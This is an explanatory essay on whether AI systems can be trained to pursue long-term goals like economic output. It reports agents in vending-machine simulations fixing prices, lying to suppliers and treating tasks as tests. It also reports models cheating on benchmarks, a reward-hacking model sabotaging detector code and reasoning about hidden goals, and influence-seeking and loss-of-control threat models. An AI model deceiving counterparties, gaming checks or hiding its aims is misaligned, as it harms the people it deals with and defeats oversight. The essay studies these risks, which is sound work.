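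Christiano's best argument was that "follow instructions" has a close rival, which is to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Training rewards the ratings. Suppose a system could gain an undeserved rating by misleading the grader on a share f of its training tasks, and would gain an average of g extra points each time. Then

extra reward from seeking ratings = f × g

If f is 1% and g is half a point, seeking ratings scores only 0.005 points more per task. But it always scores more, as long as the system misleads graders only when they won't catch it, so more training of the same kind cannot reverse the advantage.

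Ngo's best answer was that a system may first form the aim of doing what people ask, and that later training may be too weak to replace it. Early in training, the system is bad at fooling people, so f is close to zero. It constantly deals with instructions and the intentions behind them, but it may have no concept of the reward itself, just as people evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. Christiano thought that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them. In a later example, the solver in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment learned to write comments imitating its judge.

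Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about how well people could check a finished system. Ngo pointed out that a measurement far too expensive to use in training can still help people decide whether to keep using a system. For example, the ministry could have a hundred economists spend a year reviewing its system's work, and a system never trained on such reviews would have little chance to learn how to fool them. Christiano expected developers to look for training methods that also did well in the reviews, and he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans.

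That number seems realistic for companies, but not for finance ministries. The Penn World Table has at most a few thousand more annual growth rates than that, and most of them would be of very little use in judging a particular plan. Ngo's gap between training and review would therefore be wide for economic policy. Christiano had a further objection that does not depend on the amount of data. A system that seeks high ratings would also look good in a one-year review, so the review could not show which aim the system had learned.

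Ngo and Christiano ended closer to agreement. Ngo first thought Christiano was predicting narrow aims, such as reducing reported crime. Ngo found a general aim of getting high ratings more plausible, though he had no strong opinion on how likely it was. Christiano said he would argue with anyone who put the chance of a good outcome, if people really tried, below 25% or above 75%.

He was more hopeful about short hops, in which a system generalises well enough to become moderately more capable and then helps people train the next one. The ministry could similarly check its system on 200-day projects, then on 400-day ones, doubling the length each time up to 3,200 days. But the five stages would take 17 years if it waited for the results of each.

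### Early experiments on aims

When Ngo and Christiano had this exchange, they had few experiments to refer to. Later that year, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues produced one of the first clear demonstrations. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles carried over, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

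In 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a DeepMind experiment that came closer to the question of 100 and 10,000 days. An agent earned rewards for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed attacking monsters. Training games lasted 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone. Agents trained on longer games switched to collecting apples at that point.

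The ministry's system could make the same mistake with investment, which is useful for most of a short project and wasteful once an economy has more factories than it can use. But the agents in both experiments were small networks trained only on the game, without any text about coins or apples that could have indicated what their designers intended.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

Models trained on text may already have the right concept, in which case imperfect supervision might be enough to bring it out. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by having a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, used its answers, including the wrong ones, as labels for GPT-4, and measured

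share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers where they differed from the supervisor's. On predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, it recovered only about 10%. Judging a ten-year plan is probably more like predicting preferences than like the language tasks. The language results may also be too optimistic a guide, because GPT-4's training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks but could not include the results of next decade's budgets.

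The student in these tests learned from fixed labels, so it could not cause its supervisor to make more mistakes, as a model trained by reinforcement learning can. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver improved at first under a weaker judge, then lost accuracy as it learned to exploit that judge. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out much of a strong model's skill but, if training continues, also teach it to aim for the supervisor's approval.

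### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on one task can affect a model's behaviour well beyond that task. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where such tricks worked.

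The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tasks, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about hiding harmful ones in about half of its responses. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The detectors it produced were on average only 65% as effective as those from ordinary models.

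Ordinary safety training, with prompts that resembled chatbot conversations, only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked better:

- They prevented the model from cheating in the first place.
- They used a wider variety of situations in safety training.
- They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

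The researchers made cheating easy to learn by supplying the documents and choosing the tasks, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training. But the tasks and the training method were real. A system's training history therefore matters to a ministry even if the system never trained on economic data, because a model that learned to fake test results in a simulated office might also mislead the people who read its budgets.

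Jan Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect earlier in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

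### What human text changes

Both experiments suggest that a model's response to training depends partly on what the rewarded behaviour means in human writing. In stories and news reports, people who cheat and deceive in one setting often do so in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model rewarded for cheating may pick up the rest of that pattern, and that giving it permission to cheat prevents this. The agent in CoinRun could not have learned such a pattern, because it had no text to learn from.

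Simulated workplaces may pass on other human habits. The employees of Cirrus Sleep often burn out and rarely take time off, and The Atlantic's report raised the concern that AI systems could pick up such norms. The ministry's system could put those norms into practice, since output per person rises when everyone works longer hours.

Pretraining helps because it leaves a language model already able to understand the request. The model can explain what a minister means by "raise output" and why moving childcare from homes into nurseries would not really count. Training therefore has to select one of many aims that the model can already represent, rather than build the aim from nothing, as it did in the games. If there were 1,000 candidates and each example ruled out half of the remaining ones, ten examples would be enough to identify one. Christiano similarly suggested in 2021 that selecting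 a motivation might take very little data for a model that already had enough knowledge of the world.

This works only if the examples distinguish the aims. "Raise output as the minister means it" and "write plans that the ministry's economists will rate highly" lead to the same behaviour whenever the economists are right. To separate them, a developer has to find cases where the economists are wrong and reward the system for disagreeing with them. For a ten-year plan, the developer usually doesn't know which cases those are.

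The developer could plant an error in the simulated accounts of Cirrus Sleep that makes the manager overestimate profits, then reward a system that reports the error and penalise one that goes along with the manager's mistake. It could plant similar errors in the statistics of a simulated economy. Passing many varied tests of this sort would give the ministry some reason to trust a system's aims. But the tests would only involve mistakes the developer knew about, and a system could learn to report the kinds of errors developers plant while still telling economists what they want to hear about 2036.

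## What do today's agents do when told to maximise money?

Each of the simulated office tasks that Microsoft's researchers used for training has one correct end state, whereas a business can succeed in many ways. Its owner can still judge it by a single number, its profit. Like economic output, profit depends on many decisions, none of which determines it alone. But profit is much easier to study, because researchers can rerun a simulated firm's year as often as they like.

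The agents in these tests are only told to make money, but developers may have rewarded them for profit earlier. The tests therefore cannot separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of past rewards.

### A year with one vending machine

The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. In the first version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model managed a simulated vending machine while a second agent did the physical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock sensibly in its best run, but in its shortest it was unable to stock the machine and searched for a support team that did not exist. It warned imaginary executives that collapse was imminent, then announced that the business had closed. When the simulation continued, it sent an emergency email about "unauthorized fees". One person also played the game for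 five hours and finished with $844, against an average of about $2,200 for Sonnet, though a single attempt by one person is a weak human baseline.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives the model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to make as much money as possible, and its score is the bank balance on the last day, averaged over five runs. It finds suppliers by searching a simulated internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks a vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the business goes bankrupt if the model misses the fee for ten days.

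A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model has access to only about the last 69,000 tokens (word fragments) of its record, so it has to keep notes and set reminders. Some suppliers overcharge or promise one product and deliver another, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business.

The table combines the leaderboard of September 2026 with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

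| Model | Runs | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 |

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000, about half of what Astra made seven months later. The order of the models in the middle of the table means little, however, because the leaderboard's margin of error for Opus 5 is ±$2,094, which is larger than its lead over either Opus 4.7 or Opus 5.5.

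Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much, but a larger sum would not earn the same rate of return, because a machine in one place can sell only so many drinks. Astra's profit was about $41 a day. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for most of the year, or roughly $63,000 in all, and Astra made about a quarter of that. Andon Labs knows how the simulation works, so its estimate is closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

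A simple computer program is a more modest comparison. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a simulated network of machines that share one warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of five language-model agents did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules. Such a rule might be to order more whenever fewer than twenty cans remain. The ministry should ask for this comparison too, because even when an agent makes money, much cheaper software might have made more.

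### Shops with real customers

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model's instructions made it the owner of a vending machine, with the task "to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message customers on Slack.

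Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", but saw clear ways to fix most of the failures.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models, gave the shopkeeper software for keeping track of customers, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. Because the models, the tools and the number of shops all changed, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that customers could still manipulate the agents and that legal errors remained a problem.

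A harsher test came that December, when Wall Street Journal reporters received a kiosk with one agent as shopkeeper and another as its chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the business started with $1,000 and went broke after the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The reporters were the customers and wanted to see whether the system would break. Most shops have easier customers, but many people would have a reason to try to break an agent in charge of public money.

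Other real shops have had mixed results. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales from seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. That is about $2,000 per machine before the cost of goods, so it does not show whether any made a profit. The company later opened an AI-managed café in Stockholm. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running it, and a GPT model took over. This does not show which model is better, because Gemini started the café and the GPT model took it over when it was already running.

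### Lies and cartels

Claudius failed by being too generous, but in the simulations, newer models have often made money dishonestly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' test, several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and congratulated itself when the plan worked. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. According to Futurism, the models were told to maximise profits at all costs, which comes close to inviting such behaviour.

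In a later set of six games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Some arithmetic shows why. If three machines share 90 customers a day equally at the agreed price, each earns

30 × ($2.15 − $1.50) = $19.50

If all 90 customers go to the cheapest machine, the one that breaks the agreement earns

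90 × ($2.14 − $1.50) = $57.60

After its water sales fell to zero overnight, Opus 5 cut its own price to $2.14 the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's managers and demanded that they punish Opus for breaking the agreement. The managers accepted complaints but never acted on them.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements with competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus 5 invented cheaper offers to get lower prices from suppliers, and offered rivals wholesale discounts if they charged the retail prices it set. It never lied directly to customers, but it deliberately ignored some who were owed refunds.

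The honesty of Anthropic's models has risen and fallen between releases. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped bargaining deceptively and trying to gain power over others, but that Claude Fable 5 did both again. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price. In another Andon Labs simulation, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

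The three models from September did not collude, but each deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. When suppliers sent the same order twice by mistake, Grok 4.7 did not tell them, and it had written this down as a policy (Andon Labs, 2026).

The score rewards all of this. A lie that lowers the wholesale price of a bottle by 10 cents saves a machine that sells 30 bottles a day $1,095 a year, or about 7% of Astra's final balance. But dishonest models did not reliably make more money. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and made less than Opus 5. The final balance is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaved, and someone has to read its emails to find out.

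These counts come from few runs. A model that formed cartels in 60% of games would still have about a 5% chance of forming them in all six of six games. A group of models that colluded in half of their games would have a 6% chance of getting through four games without colluding, and the September models played only four. The evidence shows that several leading models will lie and fix prices under these conditions, but there are too few runs to rank the models by honesty. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs' researchers also treat the results as separate observations rather than a firm comparison.

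The ministry should also be careful about applying results on profit to output. Suppose customers on a street would buy 100 bottles a day at $2 each, or 60 at $3, and each bottle costs the sellers $1.50. The sellers would make $90 a day at the higher price and $50 at the lower one, so maximising profit would mean selling 40 fewer bottles.

| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 100 | $50 |
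| $3 | 60 | $90 |

A cartel that raises the price to $3 increases the sellers' profit by 80%, while the quantity people buy falls by 40%. Real output excludes price changes, so the cartel would lower the ministry's figure, and a system working for the ministry would have a reason to break up cartels. The lies to suppliers are more worrying, because they show that a model may deceive the people it deals with when that improves the figure it was told to maximise. The ministry's figure also has weak points, such as the way statisticians measure inflation.

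### Models that recognise the test

The models may have been playing a game, in which case some of this behaviour is no more dishonest than bluffing in poker. Those in the six-game contest knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that a model can excuse misconduct if it doesn't think real people are affected.

The same awareness can make a model look more honest than it is. Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and the researchers thought it refused to avoid being punished by the simulation. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused such deals on ethical grounds. The two refusals look alike in the test, but a model that refuses only to avoid punishment might accept if it judged that nobody was checking. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, however.

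新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the most extreme case. While running the vending machine, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and treated customers' complaints as exam questions.

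The agent was partly right to suspect a test, since the designers had planned for bankruptcies and refunds. But its suspicion did not help it make money. It placed small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly, and finished twelfth. An agent that had learned to see tests everywhere could also manage a real shop badly, because it might dismiss real customers who are angry and want refunds.

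Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models do. His argument seems right, but it leaves open how often the models would behave this way in real businesses. Project Vend cannot settle that question, because its first shopkeeper was a much older model whose main fault was giving things away.

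Testing models in real shops removes the doubt about whether they know they are in a simulation, but researchers cannot rerun a real shop. Andon Labs has therefore started to make what ZenML calls digital clones, which copy the state of a real business at some moment into a simulation and let different models continue from there. Researchers can then repeat the same week many times, and if the copy is good enough, a model is less likely to notice that it is in a simulation. A ministry could do something similar with a single welfare office or procurement department, though hardly with a whole economy.

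### Cheating for a score

Besides deceiving others to make money, an agent can cheat on the task itself. The non-profit Center for AI Safety measures this kind of cheating with CheatBench, which has ten categories of task, including mathematics, programming, research and professional work. Each task contains bait, such as a file with a finished solution, and the instructions do not expressly forbid using it. The test records how often a model uses the bait when doing so defeats the purpose of the task.

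Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported in September that cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The range was wider by October, when IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok.

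An Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein found designs by another agent. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them because that would be wrong, and in its next step it opened the file. One could object that using a file nobody has forbidden isn't cheating, and an office worker who found a colleague's finished report might well use it, but in at least this case the model had described looking at the designs as wrong before opening the file.

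An overall rate also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain tasks involving games but on 100% of those involving knowledge work, such as writing reports. Its overall rate would be 14.5% on a test made up of nine-tenths games and one-tenth reports, and 90.5% if those proportions were reversed. The second mix is closer to the ministry's work, which is mostly reports.

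A good result on one test does not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 has the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, yet it invented price histories for its suppliers on Vending-Bench. The two tests measure different things, since a model may follow the rules of a task and still deceive the other side in a negotiation.

Agents cheated less often in tests with explicit rules, though the tasks were also different. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on computer security exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to. The institute regards these rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks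 the details of training matter a great deal. Asking the models about their behaviour afterwards helped little, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether telling models not to cheat reduces cheating. He gave 22 models 23 security tasks under each of three instructions and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instruction, in which he listed forbidden behaviour and told the models that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more often after a warning than without one.

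A sentence or two in the instructions can therefore prevent most cheating, which is a large benefit for almost no cost. For a single task, 8.5% may even be tolerable. But the ministry's system would make thousands of decisions. If it had an 8.5% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 20 tasks would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

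## Does the lack of examples make goal-directed AI safer or more dangerous?

If an AI shopkeeper cheats its suppliers, its owner can read its emails and switch it off. Many AI safety researchers worry that more capable systems would pursue a goal so effectively that people could no longer stop or correct them, which they call *loss of control*. The shortage of examples for goals such as ten-year output could make loss of control less likely, because nobody can train a system to be good at such goals. But developers then have to train the system on something else, which it may pursue instead, and this could make loss of control more likely.

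### The case for reassurance

The reassuring argument has four premises, which different writers have supplied:

1. To take control away from people, a system would have to pursue some broad quantity, such as output, profit or its own influence, for years and against opposition.
2. A system can pursue a quantity this well only if developers have trained it on that quantity.
3. Developers cannot do this, because there are too few examples.
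4. They will therefore train systems on short tasks with results that people can check, and those systems will pursue nothing beyond their tasks.

The premise about scarce examples is the best supported. The Penn World Table's 1,295 country-decades are far too few, and Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe a further obstacle. Suppose a system takes H actions and gets a reward only at the end, and each action has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching a reward is then

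(1 − p)^H

With p at 1%, the system gets through 100 actions about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. But the obstacle is much smaller for a system that is already competent. With p at 0.01%, it would get through 1,000 actions about 90% of the time.

Ngo raised a related doubt in 2021 about AI systems that learn to commit crimes by trial and error. He asked how anyone could train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. He also asked how a police department's system, trained to reduce reported crime, would stop surveys from revealing the real amount of crime. He concluded that a system would need reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a person's to succeed, because people would actively resist such schemes.

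His conclusion makes narrow systems look fairly safe, but it also undermines the premise that a system must train on a quantity to pursue it. A system can learn general reasoning from other tasks. Byrnes has pointed out that people went to the moon without training on earlier moon landings. Today's agents also pursue profit over a simulated year when told to, although developers may have rewarded some of them for profit before. A weaker version of the premise, that systems are much worse at goals they have not trained on, is more plausible, but that would protect people only while the gap in skill lasted.

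### Would short tasks be enough?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI system with long-term goals, such as devising a strategy to maximise a country's GDP over the next generation. Short-term goals include designing a bridge, writing software to a specification or choosing shares for the coming week. Barak and Edelman doubt that systems with long-term goals would dominate, because they would have to compete with people who use short-term AI. Their thought experiment compares a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI.

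In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed organising AI along these lines, as a large collection of services that each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources and time. The ministry could ask one service for a traffic forecast, another for a port design and a third to check both for mistakes. Only the ministers would be working towards output in ten years' time, so they would get much of the benefit of AI without an agent that had its own plan for the decade. But somebody has to combine the services' results, and a ministry short of time might give that job to an AI system too.

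Barak and Edelman think a long-term planner would gain little from superior intelligence because the distant future is so hard to predict. A simple model of forecasting shows how this could happen. Let e be the error in a forecaster's knowledge of the present, E the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and d the time in which errors double. The forecast is useful for a period of

T = d × log₂(E/e)

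Knowing the present a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten doubling times. If errors in an economic forecast doubled every three months, that enormous improvement would extend the forecast by two and a half years. (Barak and Edelman do not claim that real economies meet the strict mathematical definition of chaos.)

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on the abilities in which AI would excel. This is weak evidence, because companies choose executives for many reasons, including their contacts, and differences between people reveal little about a system that can run thousands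 of copies of itself.

Unpredictability is also a better argument against elaborate plans than against long-term goals. A system that revises its plan every month doesn't have to foresee 2036, and money, allies and access to computers would be useful to it in almost any future. One reader of the essay objected that a hostile system would need only one long-term strategy that people couldn't match. Another pointed out that scientists pursue long-term goals too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Some of the research people want from AI may therefore require the same kind of long-term planning as running a company.

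### Can short-term training produce long-term aims?

Barak and Edelman also argue that a system trained on short tasks will not develop long-term aims unless those aims help with the tasks. They assume that, by default, a trained system maximises the objective it was trained on. Suppose a developer rewards an AI programmer for each program that passes its tests, and later lets it write the tests as well. The system could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for writing it, and then pass easily for months. Barak and Edelman think it wouldn't, because training rewarded it for each task separately and never for the total.

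They give a real example from GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word of human text. After a long run of "blah", the next word is very likely to be "blah" as well. Suppose each word of ordinary text has a probability of 10%, while "blah" has 0.1% for the first ten words and 99% from then on. Adding up the natural logarithms of the probabilities over 1,000 words gives

ordinary text: 1,000 × ln(0.1) ≈ −2,303

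repeated "blah": 10 × ln(0.001) + 990 × ln(0.99) ≈ −79

A model whose goal was to make its whole output as predictable as possible would repeat "blah" forever, even if that meant producing ten unlikely words. GPT-3 did not do this, because its training text came from people and its own output did not affect what it had to predict next.

In a footnote, Barak and Edelman concede that training in short episodes might still accidentally produce a system with long-term goals. They expect this to be easier to avoid than the wrong goals in a system meant to care about the long term.

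Christiano replied to them online and described how the accident could happen. A company rewards the AI systems that write its software according to what users report in the first hour, and some of the systems learn to suppress complaints. Weeks later the company discovers this, marks those cases as bad and retrains the systems. They may learn not to tamper with complaints, or they may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company will eventually catch, which requires them to care about what happens later.

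Christiano's illustration starts with 95 short-term systems that tamper whenever doing so benefits them immediately, and 5 long-term ones that behave well as long as someone might catch them. The table adds the assumption that each round of checks removes 90% of the tamperers.

| Rounds of checks | Short-term systems left | Long-term systems left | Share that is long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
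| 1 | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 5 | 84% |

The result depends on the starting mix containing no honest systems, and nobody knows which mix is realistic. If 50 of the 95 short-term systems simply did their job, they would also pass every check, and the long-term share would rise only to about 9%.

One person replied to Christiano that businesses would have to ignore a known danger, and that some of the tampering would be discovered and cost them money. Barak said that companies could give each system a concrete measure to improve, such as how fast a web page loads, and have separate systems write and test the code. Christiano compared this to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. He would accept a 75% chance that the problem never arises with current methods, but he thought 99% would be hard to defend. Barak did not want to give a probability.

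### The case for worry

The worrying argument starts from the same shortage of examples:

1. People will give AI systems responsibility for broad goals, because those who do so will get ahead of those who don't.
2. As examples are scarce, developers will either train the systems on measurable proxies or rely on transfer from other tasks.
3. A system trained on a proxy will raise the proxy at the expense of the real goal.
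4. A system that relies on transfer may have acquired some other aim, and may behave well only for as long as that serves its aim.
5. People will not notice in time, or will no longer be able to do anything about it.

Christiano described both kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, but not other goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which work. But nobody can learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

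Over time, Christiano expects companies to make profits by manipulating customers, and police forces to create a false sense of security by suppressing complaints. In the ministry's case, a system trained on early growth and ministers' satisfaction might gradually learn to choose which reports ministers see. People repair each proxy as it fails, until the repairs become too complicated and they leave the work to AI systems that also learned by trial and error. Many people get richer in the meantime, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

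The second part is about systems that seek influence. Training tries a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because good scores lead people to give it more responsibility. Its score therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a system that wanted what its developers intended. Testing whether systems seem friendly could make this worse, because it rewards influence-seekers for seeming friendly.

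Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it "very plausible" that they would appear by default. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right aim before it could plan well enough to benefit from deception. In the scenario he calls "going out with a bang", the systems are useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes many of them fail together, and people can't recover.

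Researchers have since shown that training can lead to unintended aims. For example, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved elsewhere. But sabotaging code during an experiment is very different from waiting years for an opportunity, and these experiments did not test whether models would do that.

### Ngo's critique and Christiano's replies

In January 2021, Ngo divided the first part of Christiano's essay into four claims and disputed each of them. Christiano replied in the comments.

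| Christiano's claim | Ngo's objection | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will manipulate customers and hide crime | This takes general reasoning, and general systems could also learn vaguer, better goals | The systems he has in mind do understand the world well |
| AI will strengthen existing pressure towards measurable goals | Big companies have money to spare, and governments regulate the largest industries | Competition need not become fiercer, because measurable goals will become easier to reach |
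| Countries that slow down will fall behind | Military advantage depends on a few technologies, not on changing all of society | American officials worry a great deal about falling behind China |
| The economy will become too complicated to correct | Automation makes it easier to monitor, and millions of systems with different goals will mostly cancel out | Those who pursue measurable goals succeed more often and so control more and more resources |

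Ngo also thought two general expectations about technology counted against the story. The first is that new technologies usually do more good than harm. For example, Google's search engine gave people better access to information even though the company mainly optimised it for simple measures. The second is that people usually stop using a technology in ways that do great damage. He also wished politicians would try harder to raise measurable quantities such as GDP, since they ignored most of economists' advice on how to do it.

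The dispute about competition depends partly on speed. Suppose organisations with measurable goals start with half of all resources and grow by 5% a year, while the rest grow by 3%. After t years, their share is

1 / (1 + (1.03/1.05)^t)

The first group's share comes to 55% after ten years and 72% after fifty, which leaves people plenty of time to react. If AI let that group grow by 25% a year and the rest by 5%, its share would reach 85% within ten years. Christiano told Ngo that he thought a massive acceleration of growth was quite likely, and that his story would sound very different to readers who didn't expect one.

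Ngo later added a note that he had read Christiano as warning about competitive pressure to use narrow systems trained on simple measures. Christiano seemed not to have meant this, so Ngo no longer fully endorses that part of his critique. His point that narrow systems couldn't plan extortion therefore doesn't address Christiano's argument. His objections about regulation and wealthy companies remain reasonable, since they don't depend on how narrow the systems are. Christiano said that his story was probably unrealistic in many details.

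Another online critic argued that people soon notice when a new method solves the wrong problem, and compared Christiano's systems to the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best combination of quantities within given limits. Its inventor, George Dantzig, used it early on to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet. Someone replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, whereas an AI system that acts by itself may do damage before anyone checks its answer. A ministry that reads every draft budget can also reject a bad answer before acting on it, but a cut to teacher training is harder to recognise as a mistake than 500 gallons of vinegar.

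The same critic noted that GDP is easy to measure but gives a system at most a few hundred data points per country. *What failure looks like* mainly concerns goals that people can measure quickly and often. The ministry's system is therefore more likely to be trained on ministers' approval or early growth than on ten-year output, and it would learn to exploit those quicker measures.

### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

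Ngo also argued that it should be easier to give good goals to capable systems. A person can follow a vague instruction after very few examples, and a sufficiently general AI system should be able to do the same. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes between understanding an objective and being motivated to pursue it, which this argument conflates. A system may have the understanding without the motivation. For example, a model that can explain why moving childcare into nurseries doesn't really make a country richer may still recommend the move if training rewarded it for measured growth.

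Carlsmith's distinction weakens Ngo's reassurance, but it also weakens careless versions of the worry, because a system that understands how it could seize control of a ministry may have no inclination to do so.

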